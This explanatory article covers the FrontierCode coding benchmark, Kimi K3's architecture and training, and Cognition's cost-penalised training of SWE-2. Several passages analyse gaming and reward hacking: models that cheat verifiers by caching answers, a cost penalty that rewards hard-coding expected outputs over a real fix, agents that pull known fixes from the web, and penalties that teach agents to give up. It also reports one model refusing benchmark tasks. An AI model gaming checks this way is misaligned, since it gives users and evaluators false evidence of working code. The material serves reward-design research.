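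A model's score cannot exceed its pass rate, and dividing the score by the pass rate gives the average mark of the solutions that passed. Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, scored 29.3% on Diamond with a pass rate of 30.2%, according to Digital Applied (2026), a summary of Anthropic's technical report on the model, so its passing solutions averaged 97%. Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% with a pass rate of 14.5%, so its passing solutions averaged 92%. Kimi K3's also averaged about 92% on the later version of Extended, where it scored 58.2% with a pass rate of 63.6%, according to a Cognition statement reposted by TraeAI. Models therefore differ mainly in how often they meet every blocking criterion, while the finer marks for style change the score by only a few points.

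Some blocking criteria are about design. One real task was to make a C++ program print all its warnings through a new function. When a warning ran to several lines, Opus 4.8's solution sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The text on the screen was the same, but if a programmer later changed the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line of each would end up there. The maintainer had ruled this out with a blocking criterion, so the solution failed.

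FrontierCode allows no second attempt, whereas a human reviewer might well have asked for a small correction and merged the change an hour later. It is unclear how well people would do under the same rule. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human changes they saw, even though the real projects had accepted all of them. Lu and colleagues report no human score, so a score of 50% on FrontierCode does not necessarily mean that a model is half as good as a professional programmer.

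### Quality checks and the 81% figure

Before a task enters the benchmark, its author plays a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. Devin searches for other ways to cheat. This exposes false positives, which are wrong solutions that the grading accepts. To find false negatives, which are correct solutions that the grading rejects, the author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference one. If it fails, the rubric is too rigid.

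The author then writes four more solutions of varying quality to make sure the scores spread out between 0 and 100%. An experienced team leader reviews the task and usually sends it back for changes at least once. A Cognition researcher does the final review. Researchers also try to solve a random sample of tasks themselves to check that the instructions are clear.

According to Cognition, FrontierCode's false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. This is a relative reduction, so if SWE-Bench Pro's tests wrongly accepted 20 out of every 100 solutions, for example, FrontierCode's would wrongly accept about 4. Lu and colleagues are inconsistent about what the figure covers. At the start of their post, it is the reduction in false positives compared with SWE-Bench Pro, but further down it is the reduction in all grading errors, including false negatives, compared with "other leading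 benchmarks". The first version is more specific and probably safer to rely on.

Cognition made this comparison itself, by analysing agents' attempts at the tasks. SWE-Bench Pro is also not a demanding standard. In OpenAI's audit, human reviewers identified tests that checked too little, the flaw that produces false positives, as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks. Even so, FrontierCode's checks address the faults that OpenAI and METR found, and few benchmarks have had as much expert time spent on each task.

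### What changed in version 1.1

Cognition had moved to FrontierCode 1.1 by 8 July, when it released SWE-1.7. According to *FrontierCode 1.1*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's benchmark collection, a new rule lets agents go online for legitimate purposes, but a run scores zero if the agent consults a source that contains the solution. The new version also omits Diamond and reports only Main and Extended.

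The rule addresses the risk that an agent with internet access could find the code that the maintainers eventually wrote. FrontierCode's task descriptions are secret, but the projects are public. Hyrax (2026) reports that Cursor examined Opus 4.8's successful attempts on SWE-Bench Pro at its highest effort level and found that in 63% of them the model had retrieved the known fix from the web or the project's change history. When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor did not conclude that every benchmark should cut off the internet, since finding information is part of a programmer's job. Version 1.1 takes a similar position, although someone still has to decide which searches were unfair.

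Scores from the two versions cannot be compared, as results for the same models make clear:

| Model and task set | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, Extended | 51.8% | 59.6% |
| Opus 4.8, Main | 34.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.5, Main | 25.5% | 43.0% |

A rule that turns some scores into zeros cannot raise an average, so something else must have changed too, perhaps the tasks, the rubrics, or the agents' tools and internet access. The increases also differ between models. Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 8.8 points on the old Main and by 3.5 on the new one, so old scores cannot be converted by adding a fixed number of points. Effort levels could explain some of this difference, because the older GPT-5.5 figure is from Anthropic's report and may not be for that model's best setting.

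Fable 5 scored 46.3% on Main in FrontierCode 1.0, and SWE-2 scored 50.0% in version 1.1. A reader who compared these scores directly would wrongly conclude that SWE-2 had beaten Fable 5. The same problem applies to scores from version 2.0, which followed in the autumn.

### A company that competes on its own benchmark

Cognition designs and runs FrontierCode, and tests its own models on it. When it published SWE-1.7's results, several Hacker News users doubted the FrontierCode score because Cognition had made the benchmark itself. Another user in the thread, *SWE-1.7 Reach Near GPT 5.5 and Opus Intelligence*, noted that Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K2.7 Code well below GLM 5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, while Cognition's charts put K2.7 ahead. The user took this as a sign that Cognition had picked benchmarks that suited it. The rankings may differ only because the benchmarks measure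 different skills, but the mismatch is a reason for caution.

A company can have an advantage on its own benchmark without cheating. Cognition's researchers decide what counts as good work when they build training tasks, and they also give final approval to every FrontierCode rubric. Silas Alberti and Carlo Baronio, who both worked on the SWE models, co-authored FrontierCode. If the researchers prefer small changes, thorough tests and a certain style of code in both the training tasks and the rubrics, a model that learned those preferences in training will do well on the benchmark. A competitor's model might write equally good code in a different style and lose points for it.

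The outside maintainers are a partial safeguard, since they wrote the tasks and decided what their own projects would accept. Several of them, including Tomer Nosrati of Celery and Claudio Costa of Mattermost, have publicly endorsed the result. Their role also makes it unlikely that, as some Hacker News users guessed, FrontierCode came from the same customer sessions as Cognition's training data.

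Because the tasks are private, other developers cannot train on them, by accident or on purpose, which protects the benchmark from the contamination that undermined SWE-bench Verified. But outsiders can't inspect the rubrics, and they have to trust Cognition to keep the tasks out of its own training. Lu and colleagues offered to let all model developers use the evaluation, which would let a rival check its own score but not whether the questions are fair.

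The best evidence against serious bias is that Cognition's own models do not rank first. In LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*, a table from early October, models from Anthropic and OpenAI hold the first six places, led by Claude Opus 5.5 with 54.6%, and SWE-2 is seventh. SWE-1.7 came ninth of ten models on Extended in a chart in Cognition's *Kimi K3 is now available in Devin*. In August, Cognition's *Grok 4.6 is now available in Devin* (2026) again put two Anthropic models at the top. Cognition has a business reason to rank competitors fairly, since it sells access to many of their models through Devin and its customers need to know which to choose. Anthropic included a FrontierCode 1.1 result among the customer reports in *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, though companies are happy to quote benchmarks on which they do well.

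Cognition also lets competitors use harnesses that suit them. A Hacker News commenter discussing the launch results said that GPT models ran in OpenAI's Codex and Opus in Anthropic's Claude Code, and that each had sometimes done better in another company's harness. SWE-2 ran in Devin, while its base model, Kimi K3, ran in mini-SWE-agent, a very simple open-source harness. The gap between the two models may therefore partly reflect the harness as well as Cognition's training.

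A bias of two or three points could still exist without putting a Cognition model in first place. That would matter little when comparing SWE-2 with a model ten points behind it, but SWE-2 and Fable 5.1 were only 0.9 points apart. Main has 100 tasks, so a model that went from failing one task in all five runs to solving it perfectly every time would gain a full point.

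## July 2026: Kimi K3, the model SWE-2 starts from

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the model's weights on 27 July. Its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes K3 as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 accepts text and images and has a context window of 1,048,576 tokens. Kimi K2, released a year earlier, had 1.04 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, compared with K2's 32.6 billion, so it does more than three times as much arithmetic per token.

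### Two kinds of attention

K3 passes each token through 93 layers. Nearly every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a set of experts, which then processes the result. The main change from earlier Kimi models is in the attention part.

In ordinary full attention, a layer calculates three lists of numbers for every token. The key describes what kind of information the token contains, the value is the information itself, and the query describes what information to look for in other tokens. The layer compares the newest token's query with the key of every earlier token, then averages the values, giving the best matches the most weight. A coding agent writing a call to the shop's date function can use this to recover the function's exact name from a file it opened 60,000 tokens earlier. But the computer has to keep all those keys and values in memory,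 and the number of comparisons for each new token grows with the length of the text.

Of K3's 93 layers, 69 use **Kimi Delta Attention** (KDA) instead. A KDA layer keeps a running memory of fixed size. It has 96 units called heads, each with one table of 128 × 128 numbers, and it updates the tables at every token. *S* is the table, and *k*, *v* and *q* are the new token's key, value and query:

1. Fade: *S′* = diag(*α*) *S*
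2. Correct: *S″* = *S′* + *β* *k* (*v*ᵀ − *k*ᵀ*S′*)
3. Read: output = *q*ᵀ*S″*

In the first step, *α* is a list of 128 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each row of the table, so each row shrinks at its own rate. Some rows can therefore hold information across a whole document while others lose it within a few tokens. In the second step, *k*ᵀ*S′* is what the table currently returns for the new key. The layer updates the table to close a fraction *β* of the gap between this and the new value.

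Suppose the table returns 10 for a key. All the rows then fade by a tenth, so it returns 9. If the next token has the same key and brings the value 20, the gap is 11. With a *β* of 0.5, the table then returns 14.5, and with a *β* of 1, it returns 20 and the old value is gone. A memory that could only add would return 29, a mixture of old and new. The correction is useful in programming, where a variable often takes a new value and the old one no longer matters.

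With a fixed table, keys have to overlap once the text passes 128 tokens, so a head can no longer return one token's value by itself, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a detailed reading of Moonshot AI's technical report. For exact recall, K3 keeps full attention in the other 24 layers. One of these follows every three KDA layers, and an extra one comes at the end.

These 24 layers use multi-head latent attention (MLA), a compressed form of attention that the Chinese company DeepSeek developed. Each layer stores one short summary per token and rebuilds the keys and values of all its heads from that summary. The summary takes up 1,152 bytes, about 1/43 of what separate keys and values would need.

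### Why long sessions cost less to run

The saving depends on the length of the text. K3's KDA memory takes up about 0.23 gigabytes for a session of any length, while its full-attention layers add 27,648 bytes per token. If all 93 layers used MLA, they would add 107,136 bytes per token. That gives these totals for one session:

| Length of the text | K3's mixture | MLA in all 93 layers |
|---|---|---|
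| 1,000 tokens | 0.26 GB | 0.11 GB |
| 100,000 tokens | 3.0 GB | 10.7 GB |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 27.9 GB | 107.1 GB |

K3's design is slightly less efficient than the other design below about 2,900 tokens, a length a coding agent passes after opening a file or two. Beyond that, K3's design lets the same chips hold more sessions at once, and each new token takes less work because only 24 layers have to go back over the whole text.

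Memory is still a constraint. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* describes a test in which the developers of SGLang, a program for running large models, replayed real coding-agent sessions on eight NVIDIA chips. Output collapsed at 16 simultaneous sessions because each chip stored its own copy of the full-attention memory and the copies no longer fit. When the developers divided that memory among the chips, capacity rose from 1.5 million to 12.2 million tokens, and the system could handle 48 sessions.

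Caching also makes long sessions cheaper. In an example from Moonshot AI's report, a request contains 400,000 tokens from earlier steps and 4,000 new ones. If the server has cached the earlier tokens, it processes only the new ones. At K3's prices, the input for that step costs about $0.13 with the cache and $1.21 without it. According to *Model Drop*, Moonshot AI says over 90% of input in coding work comes from the cache. The company charges the same rates across the whole context window.

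Caching is harder with KDA because each token overwrites the tables. With full attention, a server can return to any earlier point by ignoring the later entries, but with KDA it has to save copies of the tables at intervals and restart from the latest copy made at or before that point.

The long window seems to work in practice. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, K3 scored almost as well when it kept its entire history (90.4%) as when the harness compacted the history after 300,000 tokens (91.2%).

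### Attention Residuals and LatentMoE

In most large models, each layer adds its output to a running total and the next layer receives only that total, so by layer 90 the contribution of layer 3 is hard to pick out. With **Attention Residuals**, a K3 layer can give more weight to the earlier outputs that are most useful for the current token. Keeping every earlier layer's output separately available would take too much memory and communication. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that K3 therefore groups its layers into seven blocks of 12 and one of 9, and a layer weights the combined outputs of the blocks.

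**LatentMoE** makes it practical to have 896 experts in a layer. The experts are spread over many chips, and each token's data must be sent to the chips that hold its 16 experts. K3 compresses the data from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it, which halves the traffic, and expands the result afterwards. Two further experts process every token at full width and can handle common processing, so the other 896 can specialise.

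With so many experts, the router can easily send too many tokens to a few of them. Those experts then get most of the training and are chosen even more often, while others learn nothing. Earlier models used a fixed-size adjustment after every training step to make each expert more or less likely to be chosen. K3 instead uses the latest batch of scores to calculate the adjustment that would give each expert its fair share of tokens.

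Moonshot AI estimates that, thanks to these changes and to better data and training methods, training a model to predict text as well as K2 now takes 2.5 times less computing.

### Nine specialists with token budgets

After pre-training, Moonshot AI trained K3 on example solutions. It then used RL to train nine complete models, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three effort levels (low, high and max). These specialists are unrelated to the 896 experts inside each layer.

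The effort levels came from token budgets. Each problem had its own budget, and a rollout that exceeded it received a reward of −1. For example, the midnight bug might have a budget of 10,000 tokens and a redesign of the shop's payment system 80,000 (both figures are invented). Moonshot AI started with the largest budgets, which produced the max models, and gradually lowered them to produce the others.

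Because the limit depends on the problem, a low-effort model can still use more tokens on hard tasks than on easy ones. But the model earns nothing extra for staying further below the limit, so a correct fix for the midnight bug earns the same reward at 2,000 tokens as at 9,900. By contrast, the penalty Cursor used for Composer 2 rises with every extra unit of effort, as does the cost penalty Cognition used to train SWE-2 without separate specialists.

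The coding agents worked in sandboxes, each a small virtual machine. Moonshot AI created 51.2 million of them during training and evaluation. A sandbox can be idle up to 98% of the time, waiting for the model's next command, so the system could save an idle sandbox in 133 milliseconds and resume it in 49. It could also copy a finished sandbox and run the verifier on the copy.

Two other choices in the RL matter to a company building on K3. Moonshot AI varied the harness between groups of tasks, using configurations that could imitate Claude Code and Codex as well as its own Kimi Code, which should make the model less dependent on one set of tools. It also designed its verifiers assuming that the model would try to cheat. In tasks about speeding up programs for graphics chips, for example, the model lost reward if it merely stored the answers to earlier inputs or calculated with less precision.

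### Merging the specialists by distillation

Running nine separate models of this size would be impractical, so Moonshot AI merged them into one by **multi-teacher on-policy distillation**. In distillation, one model (the student) learns from another (the teacher). The simplest way is to train the student to reproduce many solutions written by the teacher. But the student then practises only on the teacher's text. When it later makes a mistake, it is in a situation the teacher's solutions never covered, and one error tends to lead to the next. *Intern-Med* (2026), a report on a medical model trained by a similar method, gives this as the reason for letting the student learn from its own attempts, which is what "on-policy" means.

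For K3, the procedure goes as follows:

1. The training program picks a task and an effort level, such as a coding task at low effort. The teacher is the specialist for that combination.
2. The student attempts the task and produces a complete rollout.
3. The teacher writes nothing. It goes through the student's rollout and calculates, for each token, how probable that token would have been if the teacher had been writing from the same point.
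4. Each token receives the reward log(*p*ₜ / *p*ₛ), where *p*ₜ is the teacher's probability for the token and *p*ₛ is the student's. The program limits the size of the reward so that a few extreme tokens cannot dominate.
5. The program adjusts the student to make well-rewarded tokens more likely, and the process starts again with another task and often another teacher.

In the midnight-bug case, suppose the student has found the faulty date function and, to keep the example simple, chooses its next action with a single token. It might edit the function at once, search for other code that uses it, or do something else:

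| Next action | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward if the student picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the function | 50% | 10% | −1.61 |
| Search for other uses | 20% | 60% | +1.10 |
| Something else | 30% | 30% | 0 |

Editing becomes less likely and searching more likely, until the student's probabilities match the teacher's and every reward is zero. With the probabilities in the table, the average reward is −0.59. Its negative, 0.59, is the reverse KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

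The advantage over ordinary RL is that the student gets a reward for each token instead of one for the entire rollout. Cursor's hints for Composer 2.5 used a similar idea, with the model's own probabilities after a hint acting as the teacher. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a merger of twelve specialists that uses more detailed feedback. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the one it picked. This removes some of the randomness but takes a lot of compute.

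Other ways of combining skills work about as well as distillation on average, so distillation is probably not the key to K3's quality. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) cites a comparison of distillation with two alternatives, averaging the specialists' parameters and running RL on all the domains together. The average scores differed by at most 1.4 points, but the gap on single benchmarks reached 8.6 points, so a merged model can be noticeably weaker in one area even when its average score is similar.

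### Coding scores and price

Moonshot AI published these results for K3 at max effort on six tests of coding agents. The last is its own benchmark:

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 84.6 |
| DeepSWE | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| ProgramBench | 77.8 | 76.8 | 77.6 | 71.9 |
| FrontierSWE | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 66.7 |
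| SWE-Marathon | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 |
| Kimi Code Bench 2.0 | 72.9 | 76.9 | 64.8 | 71.7 |

K3 beat Opus 4.8 on all six and was roughly level with the two strongest American models of the time, though Moonshot AI acknowledged that K3 trailed both overall. Some of its leads are doubtful. On 35% of the SWE-Marathon tasks, Fable 5's safeguards passed work to a fallback model, which may have lowered Fable 5's score. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 of the 80 tasks in Kimi Code Bench, which include some on cybersecurity. If those refusals were scored as zero, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 74% on the other 70, and the refusals may account for most of K3's eight-point lead.

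K3 also ranked near the top in outside tests. In blind comparisons by the evaluation company Arena, developers preferred K3's web-page code to that of every leading American model, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

K3 scored almost the same on DeepSWE in the two harnesses for which Moonshot AI gave results, with 67.5% in Kimi Code and 67.3% in mini-SWE-agent. Cognition used mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness, to run K3 on FrontierCode. The similar DeepSWE scores make it less likely that SWE-2's advantage over K3 comes mainly from running in Devin, although the choice of harness may affect FrontierCode scores differently.

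Moonshot AI charged $3 per million tokens of new input and $15 per million of output for K3, far more than the $0.95 and $4 that The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* lists for Kimi K2.6. K3 was still cheaper than Fable 5, at $10 and $50, and GPT-5.6 Sol, at $5 and $30. But on a broad set of tests by Artificial Analysis, K3 cost $0.94 per task, only 10% less than Sol's $1.04, although its tokens were 40 to 50% cheaper. K3 must have used far more tokens, perhaps one and a half times as many. A company could therefore save a lot of money by training K3 to finish the same work in fewer tokens.

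### What the licence allows and requires

The Kimi K3 License lets anyone use, modify and sell the model free of charge, including versions they have trained further. It does not oblige them to publish those versions, so Cognition was free to keep SWE-2's weights private. The conditions that Moonshot AI attached mainly affect large businesses:

- **Selling access to the model.** A company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before any commercial use if it or an affiliate runs a "Model as a Service" business and their combined revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months. Such a business gives customers access to a language model with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data.
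- **Displaying the name.** A commercial product built on K3 must prominently show "Kimi K3" in its user interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

Neither condition applies to purely internal use, or to use through Moonshot AI's own products or its certified partners. K2's licence had a similar rule about displaying the name, but Willison pointed out that the rule about selling access is new.

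The first condition exempts end-user products that offer the model only within particular features or harnesses. Devin seems to qualify, since customers give it programming jobs and Cognition's software runs the model. The exemption would less clearly apply if Cognition also sold direct access to SWE-2 for customers to use in their own programs.

The display rule has no such exception, and it covers models derived from K3. Cognition's revenue in September was running at roughly $75 million a month, far above the threshold. The standard terms require K3's name to appear in the product, so naming it in a launch post would not be enough. Cognition could avoid the requirement by using K3 through a certified partner or by negotiating its own terms with Moonshot AI.

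### What Moonshot AI left for others to improve

K3 had already learned to search a repository and run tests, so Cognition could not expect the large gains that come from teaching those habits to a newly pre-trained model. Even a small improvement in K3's coding is therefore evidence of what further RL can do.

There was still reason to expect some improvement. A student trained only to match its teachers is unlikely to become much better than they are, whereas RL rewards any solution that works, including one that no teacher would have found. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) makes this argument for running RL after distillation, which is the order Cognition's training of K3 followed.

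However, the distillation makes it harder to tell where any gain came from. If K3 lost some coding skill when Moonshot AI merged the specialists, further RL may have partly restored what the coding specialist could already do. Cognition gained five to six points on many benchmarks, less than the 8.6 points by which merging methods can differ on a single test. Only a comparison between SWE-2 and Moonshot AI's original coding specialist could show how much of the gain was new.

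## September 2026: training with a penalty on cost

Moonshot AI produced K3's effort levels by training separate specialists and then merging them. Cognition trained all three of SWE-2's levels together in a single RL run, with a reward that falls as a rollout becomes more expensive. Cognition gives the formula as:

*R* = *S* − *λ*ₑ*C*

*S* is 1 if the rollout succeeds and 0 if it fails, *C* is its cost, and *λ*ₑ is the penalty per unit of cost at effort level *e*. Cognition matched each *λ*ₑ to the local slope of K3's Pareto frontier, which is the extra share of tasks K3 solves per unit of added cost at that point.

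The model needs to be told which effort level applies. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on a model with a similar one-run method, describes a line in the prompt that states the effort as a number from 1 to 100. The length penalty shrinks as the number rises. DeepSeek trained on only a few values, but users can also choose the ones in between. SWE-2 instead has three fixed settings.

A penalty on cost also covers the files the model reads. At K3's prices, a 20-token command to open a file costs 0.03 cents, but reading a 5,000-token file costs 1.5 cents, and rereading it from the cache at each of 50 later steps costs another 7.5 cents. Cognition wanted the penalty to reflect users' actual costs as directly as possible. If *C* follows prices like these, the model loses reward for opening files it doesn't need, the habit that annoyed SWE-1.7's users.

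### Three effort levels on one curve

An invented curve shows what matching the slope achieves. Suppose K3's solve rate depends on *c*, the average cost of a rollout in dollars, as follows:

solve rate = 0.60 − 0.20/*c*

The slope of this curve is 0.20/*c*², so it flattens as spending rises. The three effort levels are at these points:

| Effort level | Average cost | Solve rate | Slope, used as *λ* |
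|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | $1 | 40% | 0.20 |
| High | $2 | 50% | 0.05 |
| Max | $4 | 55% | 0.0125 |

An extra ten cents per rollout buys about two percentage points at medium but only an eighth of a point at max. Dividing 1 by *λ* gives the price at which a success stops being worth paying for, which is $5 at medium, $20 at high and $80 at max. Individual rollouts then earn these rewards:

| Rollout | Medium | High | Max |
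|---|---|---|---|
| Success costing $1 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Success costing $4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Failure costing $4 | −0.80 | −0.20 | −0.05 |

The expensive success earns a quarter as much as the cheap one at medium, but nearly as much at max. This difference is a reason to compare rollouts only with others at the same level, as DeepSeek does. Otherwise the training program could treat a medium rollout as poor work merely because its penalty is higher.

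With the penalty for high, the average reward is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 at the $1 point, 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 at the $2 point and 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35 at the $4 point. The reward is highest at the $2 point, where high already is. Medium and max, with their own penalties, also earn the most at their current points, so no level gains by moving along the curve. To earn more, the model has to solve more tasks for the same money or the same number for less. If all three levels shared a *λ* of 0.05, they would all move towards $2 and the effort setting would stop making a difference.

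Training might, for example, improve the curve to 0.65 − 0.15/*c*. With the same three penalties, medium would be at $0.87 and 48%, high at $1.73 and 56%, and max at $3.46 and 61%. All three would be cheaper and better than before. *Cognition, Kimi K3 기반 코딩 모델 SWE-2 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the release post, describes a chart of the real curve moving in the same direction, with the medium, high and max points all shifting up and to the left during training.

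The penalties come from K3's frontier, but training changes that frontier. If extra spending becomes less useful at some point on the new curve, the fixed *λ* there is too high for the old level of spending, so the model spends less, as it did in the example. If the curve had risen by five points everywhere, its slopes would have stayed the same, and so would the costs.

### Why the penalty is a straight line

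The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the average reward at one effort level is:

average *R* = solve rate − *λ* × average cost

The two quantities on the right are those plotted on a cost and performance chart. Two ways of working with the same solve rate and average cost earn the same average reward, even if their spending varies differently from task to task.

A squared penalty would treat agents with the same average cost differently. Suppose one agent always spends $2 per task and another spends $1 or $3 equally often. Both average $2, so a linear penalty of 0.05 per dollar averages 0.10 for each. A penalty of 0.05*C*² averages 0.20 for the first agent and 0.25 for the second, because the average of 1² and 3² is 5, while 2² is 4. The customer would pay about $200 for a hundred tasks in both cases, but the squared penalty would push the model towards spending the same amount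 on every task. A good agent should spend little on a one-line fix and more on a difficult redesign.

The penalty curve that Cursor used for Composer 2 bends the other way. With the constants from the earlier example and 1, 2 or 3 units of effort in place of dollars, the penalty is 1.46 for the steady agent and 1.41 for the uneven one, so the curve slightly favours uneven effort. Under a token budget like K3's, set at the equivalent of $2.50 per task, the steady agent would never go over, and the uneven one would be penalised half the time.

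Cognition had used the same kind of averaging argument in April for SWE-check, a model that looks for bugs in a programmer's latest changes. Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing SWE-Check* that they wanted to raise an F-score, which combines precision (the share of reported bugs that are real) and recall (the share of real bugs that the model reports). The average of several rollouts' F-scores can differ from the F-score calculated from their average precision and recall. For example, if one rollout has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, and another has the reverse, each has an ordinary F-score of 0.33. But their average precision and recall are both 0.6, which gives an F-score of 0.60.

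Feng and colleagues therefore replaced the F-score with a straight-line approximation around the model's starting values. This gave each rollout a reward equal to its recall plus half its precision. Recall got the larger weight even though the team had chosen a version of the F-score that emphasises precision, after early models reported too many harmless changes as bugs. The weights depend on the model's starting values, and they imply that recall was initially only about a third of precision, so a gain in recall would raise the score more than an equal gain in precision.

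Matching *λ* to a slope is a similar approximation, reliable only near the starting point. Feng and colleagues found that their slopes changed little during training, so they kept them fixed, but they suggested recalculating them if a model moved too far from where it started.

### When the penalty is too high or too low

In the invented example, a *λ* of 0.01 at medium would make $4.47 the best amount to spend, so medium would cost more than max. With no penalty, the model would keep spending as long as extra work helped even slightly.

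Too high a penalty is more dangerous, because an agent that gives up immediately then gets a higher average reward than one that tries. This happens above 0.45 per dollar. At 0.45, the best point on the curve is a 30% solve rate at a cost of 67 cents, which gives an average reward of zero.

Even with a sensible penalty, the model can earn more reward by abandoning some tasks. Once it has spent $2 without progress, it can't recover the reward lost to that spending. Another dollar is then worth spending only if it raises the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points at medium, or 1.25 points at max. A customer who pays for failed attempts may well prefer an agent that stops early on a hopeless task.

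When all eight attempts at a task fail, the model learns nothing from ordinary RL because every reward is zero. With a cost penalty, failures that cost between $1 and $4 receive rewards between −0.20 and −0.80 at medium, so training favours the cheapest, even if a more expensive attempt came much closer to a solution. Too many tasks of this kind could make the model give up on hard problems that it might have learned to solve.

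In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of collapse in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on mathematics problems and gave a reward of 1 only for correct answers of up to 4,000 tokens. When they used only problems that the model solved in at most four of eight attempts, its answers became too short and its accuracy fell. They attributed this to a shortage of correct answers, which made the pressure to be brief the dominant signal. Training on the easier problems was stable, and the resulting model did about as well on difficult competition questions as one trained on the full set.

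K3 was already a strong coder, so many of its attempts would have succeeded from the start, which makes a collapse less likely for SWE-2, provided the training tasks are not too hard. The results from a small mathematics model may also apply only partly to a coding agent a thousand times larger.

The same experiments support having a separate penalty for each level. Of the four length rewards that Wu and colleagues compared, the most aggressive worked best when answers were limited to 2,000 tokens, but it made the model's reasoning collapse when the limit was 32,000. A single penalty harsh enough for SWE-2's medium level might therefore have damaged the max level. Training one level could still affect the others, because they share the same parameters. Wu and colleagues found a similar spread between subjects, with a model trained to be brief in mathematics also becoming brief in programming.

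A cost penalty also makes cheating more attractive. Hard-coding the expected dates for the midnight bug might cost 30 cents, and fixing the date function $1. If the verifier accepts both, each earns a reward of 1 without a penalty, but at medium the cheat earns 0.94 and the real fix 0.80.

Running tests is cheap by comparison. A test run that costs five cents takes 0.01 off the reward at medium, so it raises the expected reward if it increases the chance of success by more than one percentage point. A well-chosen *λ* should therefore discourage pointless checks without teaching the model to skip useful ones.

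### Successes that score worse than failures

In the example, a success that costs $6 at medium scores −0.20, which is less than the model would get for quitting at once. *CARE-PO* (2026), which presents a method for reducing unnecessary tool calls, argues against subtractive penalties for this reason. Its method multiplies the result's value by an efficiency factor, so every failure scores below every success, however few calls it uses.

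*CARE-PO* also measures calls against an estimate of how many the task needs. One more call counts as a third of that estimate on a three-call task and a tenth on a ten-call task, which puts less pressure on the model when the work is hard. *Ares* (2026), which trains a separate program to choose an agent's effort level at each step, offers some support for such scaling. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, training with a normalised cost penalty led to higher accuracy and about 15% fewer tokens than training with a penalty that added up the cost of every step.

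Cognition's formula has the advantage that a dollar counts the same on hard and easy tasks, so the average penalty corresponds to the average amount a customer pays. The $6 success is also a real loss if a solved task is worth $5 to the customer. For a particular bug, many customers would still rather pay $6 for a working fix than a few cents for no fix. They can choose max, where quitting scores better in this example only if a success costs more than $80.

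### Points that no penalty can select

A linear trade-off can miss some points that are on the Pareto frontier. In this invented case, all three options are on the frontier:

| Option | Cost | Solve rate | Reward at *λ* = 0.04 | Reward at *λ* = 0.10 | Reward at *λ* = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| B | $2 | 45% | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| C | $3 | 60% | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

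B never comes first. It beats A only if *λ* is below 0.05 and beats C only if *λ* is above 0.15, and no value does both. B is on the frontier but five points below the straight line from A to C, which passes through 50% at $2.

A customer loses little on average without B. Using A for half of the tasks and C for the other half costs the same $2 per task on average and solves 50% of them. B is still useful to someone who needs every task to cost about $2. The greater problem for Cognition's method is that a penalty matched to the slope inside a dent would not keep the model there. The matching point has a lower reward than the points around it, so training would push the model towards a cheaper or more expensive setting. The method works best on a curve that flattens steadily.

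Customers can also try effort levels in sequence. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested models on four benchmarks and found that higher effort often failed on tasks that lower effort solved, even where it raised the average score. Starting at the lowest level and moving up only after a verified failure did at least as well as always using the highest level, and it cost less for most proprietary models.

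On the invented curve, trying every task at medium and then using max on the 60% that fail would cost about $1 + 0.6 × $4 = $3.40, less than the $4 for max alone. It would solve at least 55% of the tasks, and more if medium succeeds on some that max fails. But the customer needs a reliable way to tell when the first attempt has failed.

### SWE-check: ability first, speed second

Cognition's experience with SWE-check seems to be evidence against training with a cost penalty from the start. Cognition and Applied Compute built SWE-check from an open-source model. It had to answer almost immediately because programmers would use it in the middle of other work. Staff had tried existing models for this, but the ones good enough to use were too slow and too expensive.

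Feng and colleagues trained the model in two phases. In the first, which was much longer, the reward measured only how well the model found bugs. In the second, they added a penalty for latency, the time a user has to wait, which they estimated from the number of tokens and tool-calling turns. They based the penalty on how long staff had used an early version before switching away. If 30% of them had left after 20 seconds, for instance, a 20-second rollout would lose 0.3.

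That penalty follows a curve because a wait of ten extra minutes will probably drive the user away, while ten waits of one extra minute might not. Money is different because ten extra dollars on one task cost a company the same as one extra dollar on each of ten tasks.

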